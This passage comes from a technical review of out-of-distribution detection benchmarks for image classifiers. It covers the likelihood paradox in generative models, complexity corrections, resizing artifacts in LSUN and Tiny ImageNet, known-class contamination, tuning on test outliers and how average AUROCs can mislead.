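The same change hurt the energy score on ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes, lowering its AUROC from 87.5% to 64.9%. Vector length is a useful cue on that dataset. The comparison did not include CIFAR-100, so it does not show why the nearest-neighbour detector ranks lower when CIFAR-100 is the ID set.

### Training without class labels

Keshtmand and colleagues tested how much near detection depends on class labels. They trained one network with labels and another, called Moco, to recognise altered copies of the same photograph, then applied a Mahalanobis detector to both. This version of the detector used a separate covariance matrix for each class, so detection still required labels.

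| ID set | Outlier set | AUROC, trained with labels | AUROC, Moco |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.5 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 93.1 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.1 | 61.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 85.8 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 65.6 | 39.8 |

Training without labels, using Moco, lowered scores on the two near pairings by about 9 and 12 points. This is plausibly because Moco keeps details that distinguish one photograph from another, while near detection needs details that distinguish classes. On digits, Moco did better than training with labels when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 it did worse, and its MNIST score was below chance. The experiment supports the claim that labels help with near classes, but not the claim that label-free training is generally better on far ones.

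### Gram matrices and earlier layers

The Gram detector, which Sastry and Oore published in 2020, measures which activations occur together within a layer. If F<sub>is</sub> is the activation of channel i at position s in the image, the entry for channels i and j is

$$G_{ij}^{(p)} = \left(\sum_s F_{is}^{\,p}\, F_{js}^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Higher values of p give more weight to strong activations. For each class, the detector records the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images. For a new image, it adds up across all layers how far the entries fall outside the predicted class's ranges.

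Summing over positions discards the arrangement of the image, so shuffling all positions within a layer would leave that layer's Gram matrix unchanged. The detector therefore responds to which patterns occur together, such as an edge with a particular colour, and not to whether they form a leg or a wheel. This should make unfamiliar animals hard to detect, because they share fur, grass and sky with the training images. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues report averages of 51.7% on the near sets and 73.4% on the far sets, which fits this explanation but does not test it.

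The BBAS experiment gives better evidence on the role of layers, because adding earlier layers raised the far average on CIFAR-100 but lowered the near average. BBAS uses different measurements, so the result supports the general point about early layers more than the specific explanation for Gram matrices.

### Why pixel models prefer house numbers

Some detectors use a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns a probability density p(x) over whole images, and the detector flags images with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a network that converts images into random noise through reversible steps, on CIFAR-10. They reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image (3,072), so a lower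 number means a higher likelihood.

| Images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10, bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| SVHN, test | 2.389 |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers from SVHN a higher likelihood than its own training images. The gap between the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole SVHN distribution had shifted, so a few odd images could not explain the gap. The failure also occurred with two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it. It did not occur when the datasets were swapped, as a Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images.

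Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause in Glow's formula. If f converts an image into noise z = f(x), then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term was slightly lower for SVHN, as a detector would need, but the second term, which measures how much f stretches the space around the image, was higher by a larger amount. The researchers then trained a version of Glow in which the stretching is the same for every image. SVHN still had the higher likelihood, so the stretching term cannot be the full explanation.

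"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" gives an alternative explanation, that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10 because its pixel values have a similar average but vary less. Suppose, in one dimension, that a model fitted to its training data is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the outliers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outliers tend to lie closer to the peak, so the model gives them a higher average density than the training data.

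For the constant-stretching model, a second-order approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{CIFAR\text{-}10}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,a_1^2 + 6.5\,a_2^2 + 14.5\,a_3^2\right)$$

The three numbers are the differences in pixel variance between CIFAR-10 and SVHN for the three colour channels. The a terms depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The result cannot be negative, whatever the network learns, because every term is a square with a positive coefficient. The authors call the approximation crude because it assumes the two datasets have equal means and is accurate only near that shared mean. As a check, they reduced the variance by moving pixel values closer to mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose as predicted.

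### Correcting for image complexity

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) proposed a broader explanation, that simple images get high likelihoods. House numbers often have smooth backgrounds and few colours, whereas CIFAR photographs contain more detail. To test the explanation, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until the image was a single flat colour. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the blocks grew, and content could not explain the rise because none of the images depicted anything.

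They then measured complexity as L(x), the size of an image file after lossless compression, in bits per dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between L(x) and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. Scoring images by file size alone, with larger files counted as more unfamiliar, gave an AUROC of 7.7% on SVHN, close to Glow's 8.3%.

Their correction subtracts the file size from the negative log-likelihood:

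$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Suppose a CIFAR photograph needs 3.4 bits per dimension under the model and 5.0 with the compressor, while a house number needs 2.4 and 3.0. Their S scores are −1.6 and −0.6, so the house number now ranks as less familiar. The compressor acts as a general model of images, and S measures how much the model trained on CIFAR improves on it.

The table gives AUROCs in percent for Glow and PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. Both used FLIF, a modern image compressor.

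| Test images | Glow: likelihood | Glow: corrected | PixelCNN++: likelihood | PixelCNN++: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 56.4 | 61.8 | 50.6 | 51.4 |

The correction works very well on digits but much less well on near classes, with a score of 73.6% on CIFAR-100. Serrà and colleagues compared the outliers with CIFAR-10 training images, and new CIFAR-10 test images score 61.8% in the same comparison. Some of the 73.6% therefore reflects whether the model was trained on an image rather than whether the image's class is new.

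The score also depends on the compressor. With Glow, the AUROC on SVHN is 78.7% for PNG, 95.0% for FLIF and 97.4% for JPEG2000. Another table in the paper lists the 95.0% under PNG, which is probably a labelling error. The same problem may affect a comparison of model sizes, where the score jumps from 78.3% to 95.0% for the largest model, possibly because the compressor changed along with the size.

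Complexity is a well-supported cause, but not the only explanation. In high dimensions, the most likely image can be very unlike a typical one. With 3,072 independent Gaussian values of variance 1, the density is highest when all values are 0, but nearly every random sample lies about 55 units from that point. A detector could therefore flag unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. Serrà and colleagues tried this with Glow and got 84.5% on SVHN but only 57.6% on CIFAR-100.

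Better density models may not solve the problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites theoretical work by Le Lan and Dinh showing that the problem can arise even when a model matches the training distribution perfectly. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, are also affected. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly influences their likelihoods, especially the part contributed by low-noise steps.

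A better density model can also be a worse detector when it models features instead of pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested this with the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis detector, using features from an ImageNet classifier. Gradually replacing the measured covariance with an identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, worsened the model's fit to ID test images but raised its AUROC on unfamiliar ImageNet classes at every step.

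The SVHN failure does not carry over directly to classifiers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, house numbers are among the easier outliers for MSP to detect. A classifier learns to separate classes rather than predict pixels, so a smooth background does not necessarily make an image score as in-distribution.

### Texture bias at 32 by 32 pixels

Geirhos and colleagues showed in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2018) that convolutional networks, the kind used in most of these benchmarks, can classify by texture more than by shape. They tested images in which the two conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. Training on images restyled to make texture unreliable made the networks rely more on shape.

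This finding supports two opposite predictions about Textures. A striped surface could strongly activate the tiger class in CIFAR-100 and get a high MSP, or an unfamiliar surface could produce unusual features and be easy to detect. The scores partly fit both predictions. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, Textures is the hardest set for the energy score and the easiest for ViM.

It is also unclear whether the finding applies to CIFAR. The conflicting images were 224 by 224 pixels, about 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image has. Shrinking a photograph to 32 by 32 removes most of its fine detail, so a CIFAR network has less texture to learn from. Researchers could test for the bias by repeating the cat-and-elephant experiment with CIFAR classes at that size, then check whether networks with a stronger bias do worse on Textures.

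Zhang and colleagues tested training on restyled images only for ImageNet. With MSP as the detector, this training lowered the average over the far sets from 90.1% to 88.4% on ImageNet-200 and raised it from 85.2% to 85.7% on ImageNet-1K. Textures is only one of the three sets in that average. The effect of texture bias on the CIFAR benchmarks is therefore still a conjecture.

### Training on sample outliers

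Outlier exposure changes the classifier rather than the score. It adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\,\mathrm{ID}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\in\,\mathrm{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k \mid x')\right]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on ID images. The second is smallest when the network gives each of the K classes the same probability on a sample outlier, which is 1% per class for CIFAR-100. The constant λ balances the two terms. After training, MSP can serve as the detector, because the network has learned to lower it on images like the sample outliers.

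Training does not directly push the network to lower MSP on images unlike the samples. Since the OpenOOD samples mostly show objects, the gain over ordinary training should be larger on the near sets. Zhang and colleagues report averages consistent with this.

| ID set | Group | MSP, ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03 | 94.82 | +6.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73 | 96.00 | +5.27 |
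| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27 | 88.30 | +8.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76 | 81.41 | +3.65 |

The training samples and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet, unlike the CIFAR images, so the resemblance could be in image source as well as in content. A network could learn to recognise ImageNet pictures by their sharpness or other traces of processing, and would then do well on Tiny ImageNet without recognising new classes.

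The near average for CIFAR-100 does not rule this out, because the full gain of eight points could come from Tiny ImageNet alone. If Tiny ImageNet reached 100%, CIFAR-10, the other near set, would be at 76.6%, below the 78.5% for plain MSP. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the same calculation gives at least 89.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.2% for plain MSP, so at least 2.4 points of the improvement on CIFAR-100 do not depend on a shared source.

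The results support the claim that sample outliers help most when they resemble the test outliers, but they are not a controlled test of it. A controlled test would train otherwise identical networks with different sample outliers, such as objects, digits and textures, and test each network on all the outlier sets.

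## Can an outlier set be detected without noticing that its classes are new?

Yes, because an outlier set can also differ from CIFAR in colour, sharpness or resizing, and any of these differences may be enough to separate the two. In one experiment, a model that scored every pixel separately reached 99% on a resized version of Tiny ImageNet. If an outlier set contains pictures of the training classes, a detector that responds only to class cannot get a perfect score, and tuning a detector on the test outliers makes it look better than it is. OpenOOD v1.5 avoids the worst of these problems, but its CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet images still come from different sources.

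### Scoring one pixel at a time

Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that benchmarks for object classifiers should treat only semantic shift as anomalous. A classifier ought to cope with a new camera or different image compression, so a detector that flags these changes raises a false alarm. Whether a change is semantic depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should recognise the bed.

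One objection to these benchmarks is that simple pixel statistics are enough to distinguish CIFAR-10 from noise, scenes or house numbers. Even a dataset of objects, such as Tiny ImageNet, carries traces of how its creators collected and processed the pictures. Rising benchmark scores could therefore mean that detectors are getting better at recognising datasets rather than new classes.

To test how little a detector needs, they built one without a neural network. It models the pixel values in each colour channel as a mixture of three Gaussians and flags images with a low likelihood. In its simplest form, such a model is

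$$\log p(x) = \sum_{c}\sum_{s} \log \sum_{m=1}^{3} \pi_{cm}\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(x_{cs};\, \mu_{cm}, \sigma_{cm}^2\right)$$

where x<sub>cs</sub> is the value of colour channel c at position s, and π, μ and σ² are the weights, means and variances of the Gaussians. Every position counts in the same way, so shuffling all the pixels of a photograph would not change its score. The model cannot recognise a wing or a wheel.

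The results are average precisions, which estimate the area under the precision-recall curve. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and about as many outliers as ID images, chance performance is about 50%.

| Outlier set | Average precision, in percent |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.03 |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06 |
| LSUN, resized | 99.77 |
| iSUN | 99.21 |

The model fails only on cropped LSUN. Most of those crops show an almost uniform patch of colour or texture, so their pixel values vary less than CIFAR's and get a high likelihood, much as house numbers do in larger pixel models. Ahmed and Courville detected these crops with an equally simple rule, based only on the total strength of the edges in each image, and got an average precision of about 87.5%.

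These results are strong evidence against the older benchmarks but are less informative about the current one, because all five sets come from the files released with ODIN, and OpenOOD does not use those files. The experiment did not include CIFAR-100, SVHN, Textures, MNIST or Places365.

A trivial rule that flags images with three identical colour channels would catch every converted MNIST image and, among the ID images, only grey photographs. Yet MSP reaches just 76% on MNIST when CIFAR-100 is the ID set. A trivial baseline therefore shows that a shortcut could solve a benchmark, but not that any particular detector uses that shortcut.

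### Holding out one class at a time

Ahmed and Courville instead recommend training on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using the tenth as the outlier class, and repeating this for every class. The training images and outliers then come from the same collection. On this test, the pixel model's average precision fell to 11.17%, where chance is 10%.

The next table gives the average precision of MSP on each held-out class, averaged over three runs. The last column gives results for a network that also learned to predict how far an image had been rotated, a task meant to make it focus on the shape of objects.

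| Held-out class | Ordinary training | With rotation task |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 49.1 | 50.4 |
| Bird | 46.6 | 51.5 |
| Airplane | 43.3 | 46.9 |
| Frog | 40.9 | 52.4 |
| Cat | 38.1 | 53.1 |
| Horse | 36.2 | 39.9 |
| Ship | 28.4 | 29.4 |
| Truck | 27.2 | 29.2 |
| Dog | 25.4 | 32.1 |
| Automobile | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| Average | 34.9 | 40.2 |

MSP does much better than chance on most classes, so its scores must depend on something besides the source of the images. It does worst on automobiles, probably because trucks are still among the training classes and the network labels automobiles as trucks with high confidence.

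Classification accuracy is a poor guide to these scores. Hiding a random square near the centre of each training image raised accuracy from 96.03% to 96.27%, but average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. The extra accuracy brought no apparent gain in detection, though the drop is smaller than the variation between runs and so isn't evidence of harm.

Zhang and colleagues object that splitting CIFAR leaves too few classes. The objection is weaker when only one class is held out at a time, because the classifier keeps nine of its ten. The shortage is mainly in outlier classes, with one per test and ten across all ten tests. The tests also require training ten separate networks, or thirty with three repeats.

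Using CIFAR-100 as the outlier set avoids both drawbacks, since it tests one network on a hundred new classes, and the datasets' shared source still keeps covariate shift low. The pixel models from the previous section provide evidence of this low shift. Their uncorrected likelihoods separated CIFAR-100 from the CIFAR-10 training images only slightly better than they separated new CIFAR-10 images from those training images, so the likelihoods are of little use for telling the two datasets apart.

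A common source does not remove every shortcut. Oranges differ from trucks in colour, so a detector could flag them by colour alone. Holding out a class has the same weakness. Ahmed and Courville point out that in ImageNet, people often hold ringneck snakes in their hands, and race cars usually appear on race tracks. A detector could flag such a class by its background. They recommend repeating the test with every class held out in turn, so that no single coincidence decides the result.

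### A fault in the resized files

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found in *CSI* that the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files released with ODIN contain artifacts from incorrect resizing, which simple image statistics can detect. Yang and colleagues trace the artifacts to nearest-neighbour interpolation, which keeps one original pixel for each new pixel and discards the rest, whereas bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring pixels.

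For example, suppose a block of four pixels has the brightness values 10, 200, 30 and 160, and has to be reduced to one pixel. Nearest-neighbour interpolation might keep the 10, while averaging all four gives 100. If the four values varied independently, the average would have half the standard deviation of a single pixel. Real neighbouring pixels are similar, so the difference is smaller, but the nearest-neighbour image is still grainier than a CIFAR photograph.

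Tack and colleagues made corrected versions of both sets. The table compares AUROCs before and after the correction, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. CSI is their method, which trains a network to distinguish each image from other images and from rotated copies of itself. Supervised contrastive training pulls images of the same class together. All the methods trained with labels use MSP as the detector.

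| Training method | LSUN: before | LSUN: after | Tiny ImageNet: before | Tiny ImageNet: after | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction, no labels | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| CSI, no labels | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 89.2 |
| Ordinary classifier | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 | 85.8 |
| Supervised contrastive | 92.8 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| CSI, with labels | 96.3 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 92.4 | 90.5 |

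The fault helped methods trained without labels the most. Without it, rotation prediction lost 11.5 points on LSUN and 7.3 on Tiny ImageNet, while the ordinary classifier lost 3.2 and 0.9. Training to recognise classes may teach a network to ignore graininess, which doesn't help distinguish a cat from a truck.

The correction also changes comparisons between methods and between outlier sets. CSI with labels beat the ordinary classifier by 7.9 points on the old Tiny ImageNet files but by 5.0 on the corrected ones. With rotation prediction, LSUN went from 10.2 points easier than CIFAR-100 to 1.3 points harder. Someone reading results from the old files could have concluded that scenes are easy to detect, when much of the score came from the resizing.

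Yang and colleagues measured the effect on other detectors by changing the Tiny ImageNet test in stages. They first replaced its test images with its validation images, then switched to bilinear interpolation, and finally counted the pictures of CIFAR-10 classes as in-distribution. MCD trains two classifiers to disagree on outliers. UDG, Yang and colleagues' own method, groups unlabelled images into clusters during training.

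| Detector | Test images, nearest neighbour | Validation images, nearest neighbour | Validation images, bilinear | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 99.8 | 97.3 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| Energy | 99.5 | 95.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| MCD | 99.9 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| UDG | 97.9 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 91.1 |

When the interpolation changed, ODIN lost 9.0 points, energy and UDG lost 5.7 each, and MCD lost 4.0. Replacing the test images affected MCD more than changing the interpolation did. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the share of outliers MCD accepted rose from 0.01% to 59.1%, although the new images came from the same 200 classes. A detector fitted to the specific test files would behave this way, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

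### Does shrinking leave a trace in Textures?

Textures might have a similar problem, because its photographs shrink by a factor of about ten or more on each side, compared with two for Tiny ImageNet. The effect would depend on the resizing software, because some programs average over the whole block that each new pixel replaces, while others blend only the few closest original pixels, which leaves more grain when the reduction is large.

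The before-and-after comparisons above cover LSUN and Tiny ImageNet but not Textures, so they do not show how much of a detector's score on Textures comes from shrinking. Another experiment by Tack and colleagues suggests that this question matters. They trained a contrastive network on a single CIFAR-10 class and used altered pictures of that class as outliers, so none of the outliers belonged to a new class. The AUROC was 76.0% for blurred pictures, 74.4% for pictures with added noise and 85.2% for rotated ones.

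The effect is hard to predict for a classifier with MSP, which barely responded to the fault in Tiny ImageNet. One could test this directly by shrinking the texture photographs with several methods and comparing the scores. One could also apply the same processing to large photographs of cats and trucks. If a detector separated these from CIFAR's own cats and trucks, it could not be responding to new classes.

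### Pictures of known classes among the outliers

Yang and colleagues relabelled Tiny ImageNet images and found that 2,502 of 10,000 show a CIFAR-100 class. A benchmark that leaves these images among the outliers penalises a detector for correctly accepting them.

Let s be the share of outliers that show a known class. A detector that responds only to class will score these pictures like ID images, so each has a 50% chance of scoring higher than a random ID image. If the detector's AUROC on the remaining outliers is A, its reported AUROC is

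$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1 - s)\,A + \frac{s}{2}$$

Even a perfect detector, with an AUROC (A) of 1 on the new classes, cannot score above 1 − s/2. For the 2,502 images, s is 0.25, so the limit is 87.5%. A detector with an AUROC of 82% on the new classes would score 74%.

FPR@95 also has a limit, which depends on the positive class. When ID images are the positives, the threshold accepts 95% of them and therefore about 95% of the known-class outliers, which is 24% of all outliers if s is 0.25. When outliers are the positives, the detector must flag 95% of them, but only 75% show new classes. To make up the other 20 percentage points, it has to flag four-fifths of the known-class outliers, and therefore about 80% of the ID images.

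The table gives these limits for a perfect detector on the original outlier sets, calculated from Yang and colleagues' counts.

| Outlier set | ID set | Share showing known classes | Highest AUROC | Lowest FPR@95, ID positive | Lowest FPR@95, outliers positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 25.0% | 87.5% | 23.8% | 80.0% |
| LSUN | CIFAR-100 | 24.3% | 87.9% | 23.1% | 79.4% |
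| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 12.1% | 94.0% | 11.5% | 58.6% |
| Places365 | CIFAR-100 | 7.5% | 96.3% | 7.1% | 33.1% |
| Places365 | CIFAR-10 | 3.6% | 98.2% | 3.4% | 0% |

A score above the limit is evidence that a detector uses something other than class. ODIN scores 99.8% on the original Tiny ImageNet test images, well above the limit of 94.0%. If the test images contain the same share of known classes as the validation images, ODIN must have distinguished ImageNet pictures of those classes, such as dogs, from CIFAR pictures with an AUROC of at least about 98%, even if it separated every new class perfectly.

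### The difference that remains after resizing

The last step of Yang and colleagues' experiment can help show whether correct resizing removed this problem. Relabelling moved 1,207 pictures to the ID side, bringing the total there to 11,207. The AUROC would fall if the detectors responded only to image source, because these pictures would score like the other Tiny ImageNet pictures. It would rise if the detectors responded only to class, because the pictures would score like CIFAR pictures. The expected AUROC in each case can be calculated from its value before relabelling.

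| Detector | Before relabelling | Expected if only source matters | Observed | Expected if only class matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 88.3 | 84.2 | 88.8 | 93.6 |
| Energy | 90.2 | 85.9 | 90.4 | 95.7 |
| MCD | 89.3 | 85.1 | 88.9 | 94.7 |
| UDG | 91.0 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 96.6 |

All four results are slightly below the middle of the range, so Tiny ImageNet pictures of known classes seem to score as less familiar than CIFAR pictures but more familiar than pictures of new classes, even with bilinear resizing. Some of the Tiny ImageNet pictures may be hard for other reasons, for example because a dog takes up only a small part of the picture.

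Classification accuracy supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 95.02% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 92.54% after they added the 1,207 Tiny ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy on the added pictures must have been about 72%, 23 points lower than on the CIFAR-10 test images. That drop is hard to reconcile with their description of the covariate shift between CIFAR-10 and these pictures as negligible.

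OpenOOD deletes the known-class pictures it identifies, so they no longer limit the score. The remaining Tiny ImageNet pictures come from a different source than CIFAR, and part of a detector's score may reflect that difference. Zhang and colleagues give the number of deleted Tiny ImageNet pictures only for CIFAR-10, so it is unclear, as with Places365, which pictures were deleted for the CIFAR-100 test. If that test used the CIFAR-10 list, it would drop valid outliers, such as dogs, and keep many of the 2,502 pictures of known classes.

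### Pickup trucks and other close classes

Yang and colleagues treat the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as disjoint, so they count all 10,000 test images of one as outliers for the other. The labels are disjoint, but a CIFAR-100 photograph of a road with a car on it would still count as an outlier for CIFAR-10, which has an automobile class.

The same formula gives the largest drop in AUROC that such overlaps could cause. Pickup trucks make up 1% of the CIFAR-100 test images. If a CIFAR-10 detector scored them exactly like ID images, the highest possible AUROC would be 99.5%. If it did so for ten of the 100 classes, the limit would be 95%. MSP's AUROC on this pairing is 87.2%, so a few near-identical classes cannot account for most of its errors.

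Overlap matters more when CIFAR-100 is the training set and CIFAR-10 supplies the outliers, because each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the outliers. If a detector could not distinguish automobiles and trucks from the vehicles in CIFAR-100, the limit would be 90%. Still, these cases differ from the golden retrievers in Tiny ImageNet, because accepting a pickup truck as a CIFAR-10 image is a real error, though an understandable one.

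### Detectors tuned on the test outliers

ODIN has two settings, the temperature and the size of the change it makes to the image. Zhang and colleagues list the original ODIN paper and Lee and colleagues' 2018 paper introducing the Mahalanobis detector among works that used the test images, including the outliers, to choose settings. Ahmed and Courville make a similar objection to ODIN, which needed separate settings for each outlier set. A deployed detector has to use a single choice of settings for outliers that nobody has collected yet.

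A made-up example shows how this raises scores. The numbers are AUROCs for one detector with three possible settings.

| Setting | SVHN | Textures | Tiny ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 86 | 83 | 83.0 |
| B | 88 | 82 | 85 | 85.0 |
| C | 84 | 80 | 87 | 83.7 |
| Best for each set | 88 | 86 | 87 | 87.0 |

No single setting achieves the 87.0% in the last row. The best one averages 85.0%, and a researcher without access to the test outliers might not choose it. MSP has no settings to tune, so comparing it with a method tuned this way is unfair. The bias also tends to grow with the number of settings a researcher tries.

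Ahmed and Courville instead fixed ODIN's temperature at 1,000 and the image change at 0.00005 in all their tests. On the held-out CIFAR-10 classes, ODIN's average precision was 36.6%, compared with 34.9% for MSP. It did better on eight of the ten classes but slightly worse on automobiles and dogs. This advantage is modest, and ODIN's score is far below the near-perfect scores on the old benchmarks.

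In OpenOOD v1.5, which tunes on separate outliers, ODIN does worse than MSP on the near sets for CIFAR-10. Tuning alone cannot explain this reversal. ODIN with a temperature of 1 and no change to the image is identical to MSP, so a search that included those settings should have at least matched MSP on the tuning images. The search range probably left those settings out.

Shafaei and colleagues proposed a stricter separation in 2018, with three datasets: one for training the classifier, a second that supplies outliers for tuning the detector, and a third that supplies outliers for testing it. A researcher might tune a CIFAR-10 detector on SVHN and test it on Textures, then swap the two. The six outlier sets in OpenOOD v1.5 would give 30 ordered pairs of tuning and test sets for each ID set.

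The v1.5 protocol requires the tuning and test outliers to come from different categories but not different datasets, so a detector can still adapt to the source and resizing of Tiny ImageNet. Tuning the detector on another collection of object photographs, while keeping the same test outliers, would show how much this adaptation helps.

Even properly separated tuning outliers can make a large difference, as they did for the far average of the curvature-based detector FOLD on CIFAR-100. Comparisons of detectors should therefore report which outliers each one was tuned on and tested on.

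## What does an average over unlike outlier sets hide?

An average AUROC hides which outlier sets raised or lowered it, and weighting the sets differently can reverse the order of two detectors. In one set of CIFAR-100 results, ODIN averages 2.6 points more than the maximum logit detector over six common outlier sets, although it scores lower on four of them. An average AUROC equals the AUROC against a mixture of the sets. The same is true of FPR@95 only when ID images are the positives, and it is not true of AUPR.

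### An average is a score against a mixture

Suppose a share w<sub>i</sub> of all outliers comes from set i, with the shares adding up to 1. Let X be a random ID image, Y a random outlier and A<sub>i</sub> the AUROC on set i alone. If no two scores are equal, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{mix}} = P\big(S(Y) > S(X)\big) = \sum_i w_i\, P\big(S(Y) > S(X) \mid Y \text{ from set } i\big) = \sum_i w_i A_i$$

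The middle step splits the probability by the outlier's source set. The result is the same if ties count as half. The identity holds for any detector, as long as the classifier, scoring rule and ID images are the same for every set.

An unweighted mean AUROC over six outlier sets gives each set a weight of 1/6. This mean equals the AUROC of a test in which each outlier is a random image from one of the six sets, with each set equally likely to be chosen. A set that a paper leaves out has a weight of zero. Yang and colleagues complain that some papers report only the datasets on which their method does well, which amounts to choosing favourable weights.

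Pooling all the outliers into one test weights each set by its size. SVHN has 26,032 test images and Textures has 5,640, so SVHN would make up 82% of a pool of the two. A detector with an AUROC of 95% on SVHN and 75% on Textures has an unweighted mean of 85.0% but a pooled AUROC of 91.4%. Neither figure is more correct in general. The size of a dataset doesn't indicate how often a deployed classifier will encounter digits or surface patterns.

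The identity does not apply to averages over different ID sets. The mean of a detector's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results comes from two different classifiers, so it is not the score of either classifier against any mixture of outliers.

### A lead that comes from two sets

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared detectors on six widely used outlier sets. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs for ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs. In the table, "LSUN" is the cropped version of the LSUN scene dataset and "LSUN-R" is the resized version.

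| Outlier set | ODIN | Maximum logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.47 | 85.21 | +12.26 |
| Textures | 77.05 | 79.33 | −2.28 |
| LSUN | 90.49 | 77.75 | +12.74 |
| LSUN-R | 77.59 | 81.63 | −4.04 |
| iSUN | 79.38 | 81.12 | −1.74 |
| Places365 | 71.96 | 73.48 | −1.52 |
| Mean of all six | 82.32 | 79.75 | +2.57 |
| Mean without SVHN and LSUN | 76.50 | 78.89 | −2.39 |

Wang and colleagues attribute ODIN's high average to SVHN and LSUN. ODIN has a higher mean than the maximum logit on any selection of the six outlier sets that includes SVHN or LSUN, and a lower mean on any selection that includes neither.

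The mixture identity implies that the better detector depends on how often each kind of outlier occurs in use. ODIN leads by an average of 12.5 points on SVHN and LSUN and trails by an average of 2.4 points on the other four sets. If SVHN and LSUN are as common as each other, and the other four are too, ODIN has the higher AUROC whenever SVHN and LSUN make up more than about 16% of the outliers. They have 33% of the weight in the six-set mean.

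ODIN's advantage on LSUN crops disappears on the resized version of the same dataset, so it does not come from the scenes themselves. LSUN crops and house numbers both tend to be smooth, so ODIN may do well on smooth images, though the scores do not test that explanation.

On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit has a higher mean than ODIN, 94.38% to 92.22%. More than half of that lead comes from Textures, where ODIN trails by 7.8 points. ODIN is ahead only on LSUN-R, by 0.03 points. The paper gives ODIN's CIFAR-10 average as 90.88%, which is probably a copying error because it matches ODIN's Places365 score.

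### Counting scenes four times

Four of the six sets show scenes, so an unweighted mean gives scenes two-thirds of the weight and digits and textures one-sixth each. If each kind of content had a third of the weight, ODIN's lead over the maximum logit would grow from 2.6 to 3.8 points, because SVHN, the digit set, would count twice as much.

LSUN-R and iSUN are nearly the same test. For each of the ten detectors that Wang and colleagues tried on ordinary CIFAR-100 classifiers, the AUROCs on the two sets differ by less than two points. An average that includes both sets is therefore likely to count the same improvement twice.

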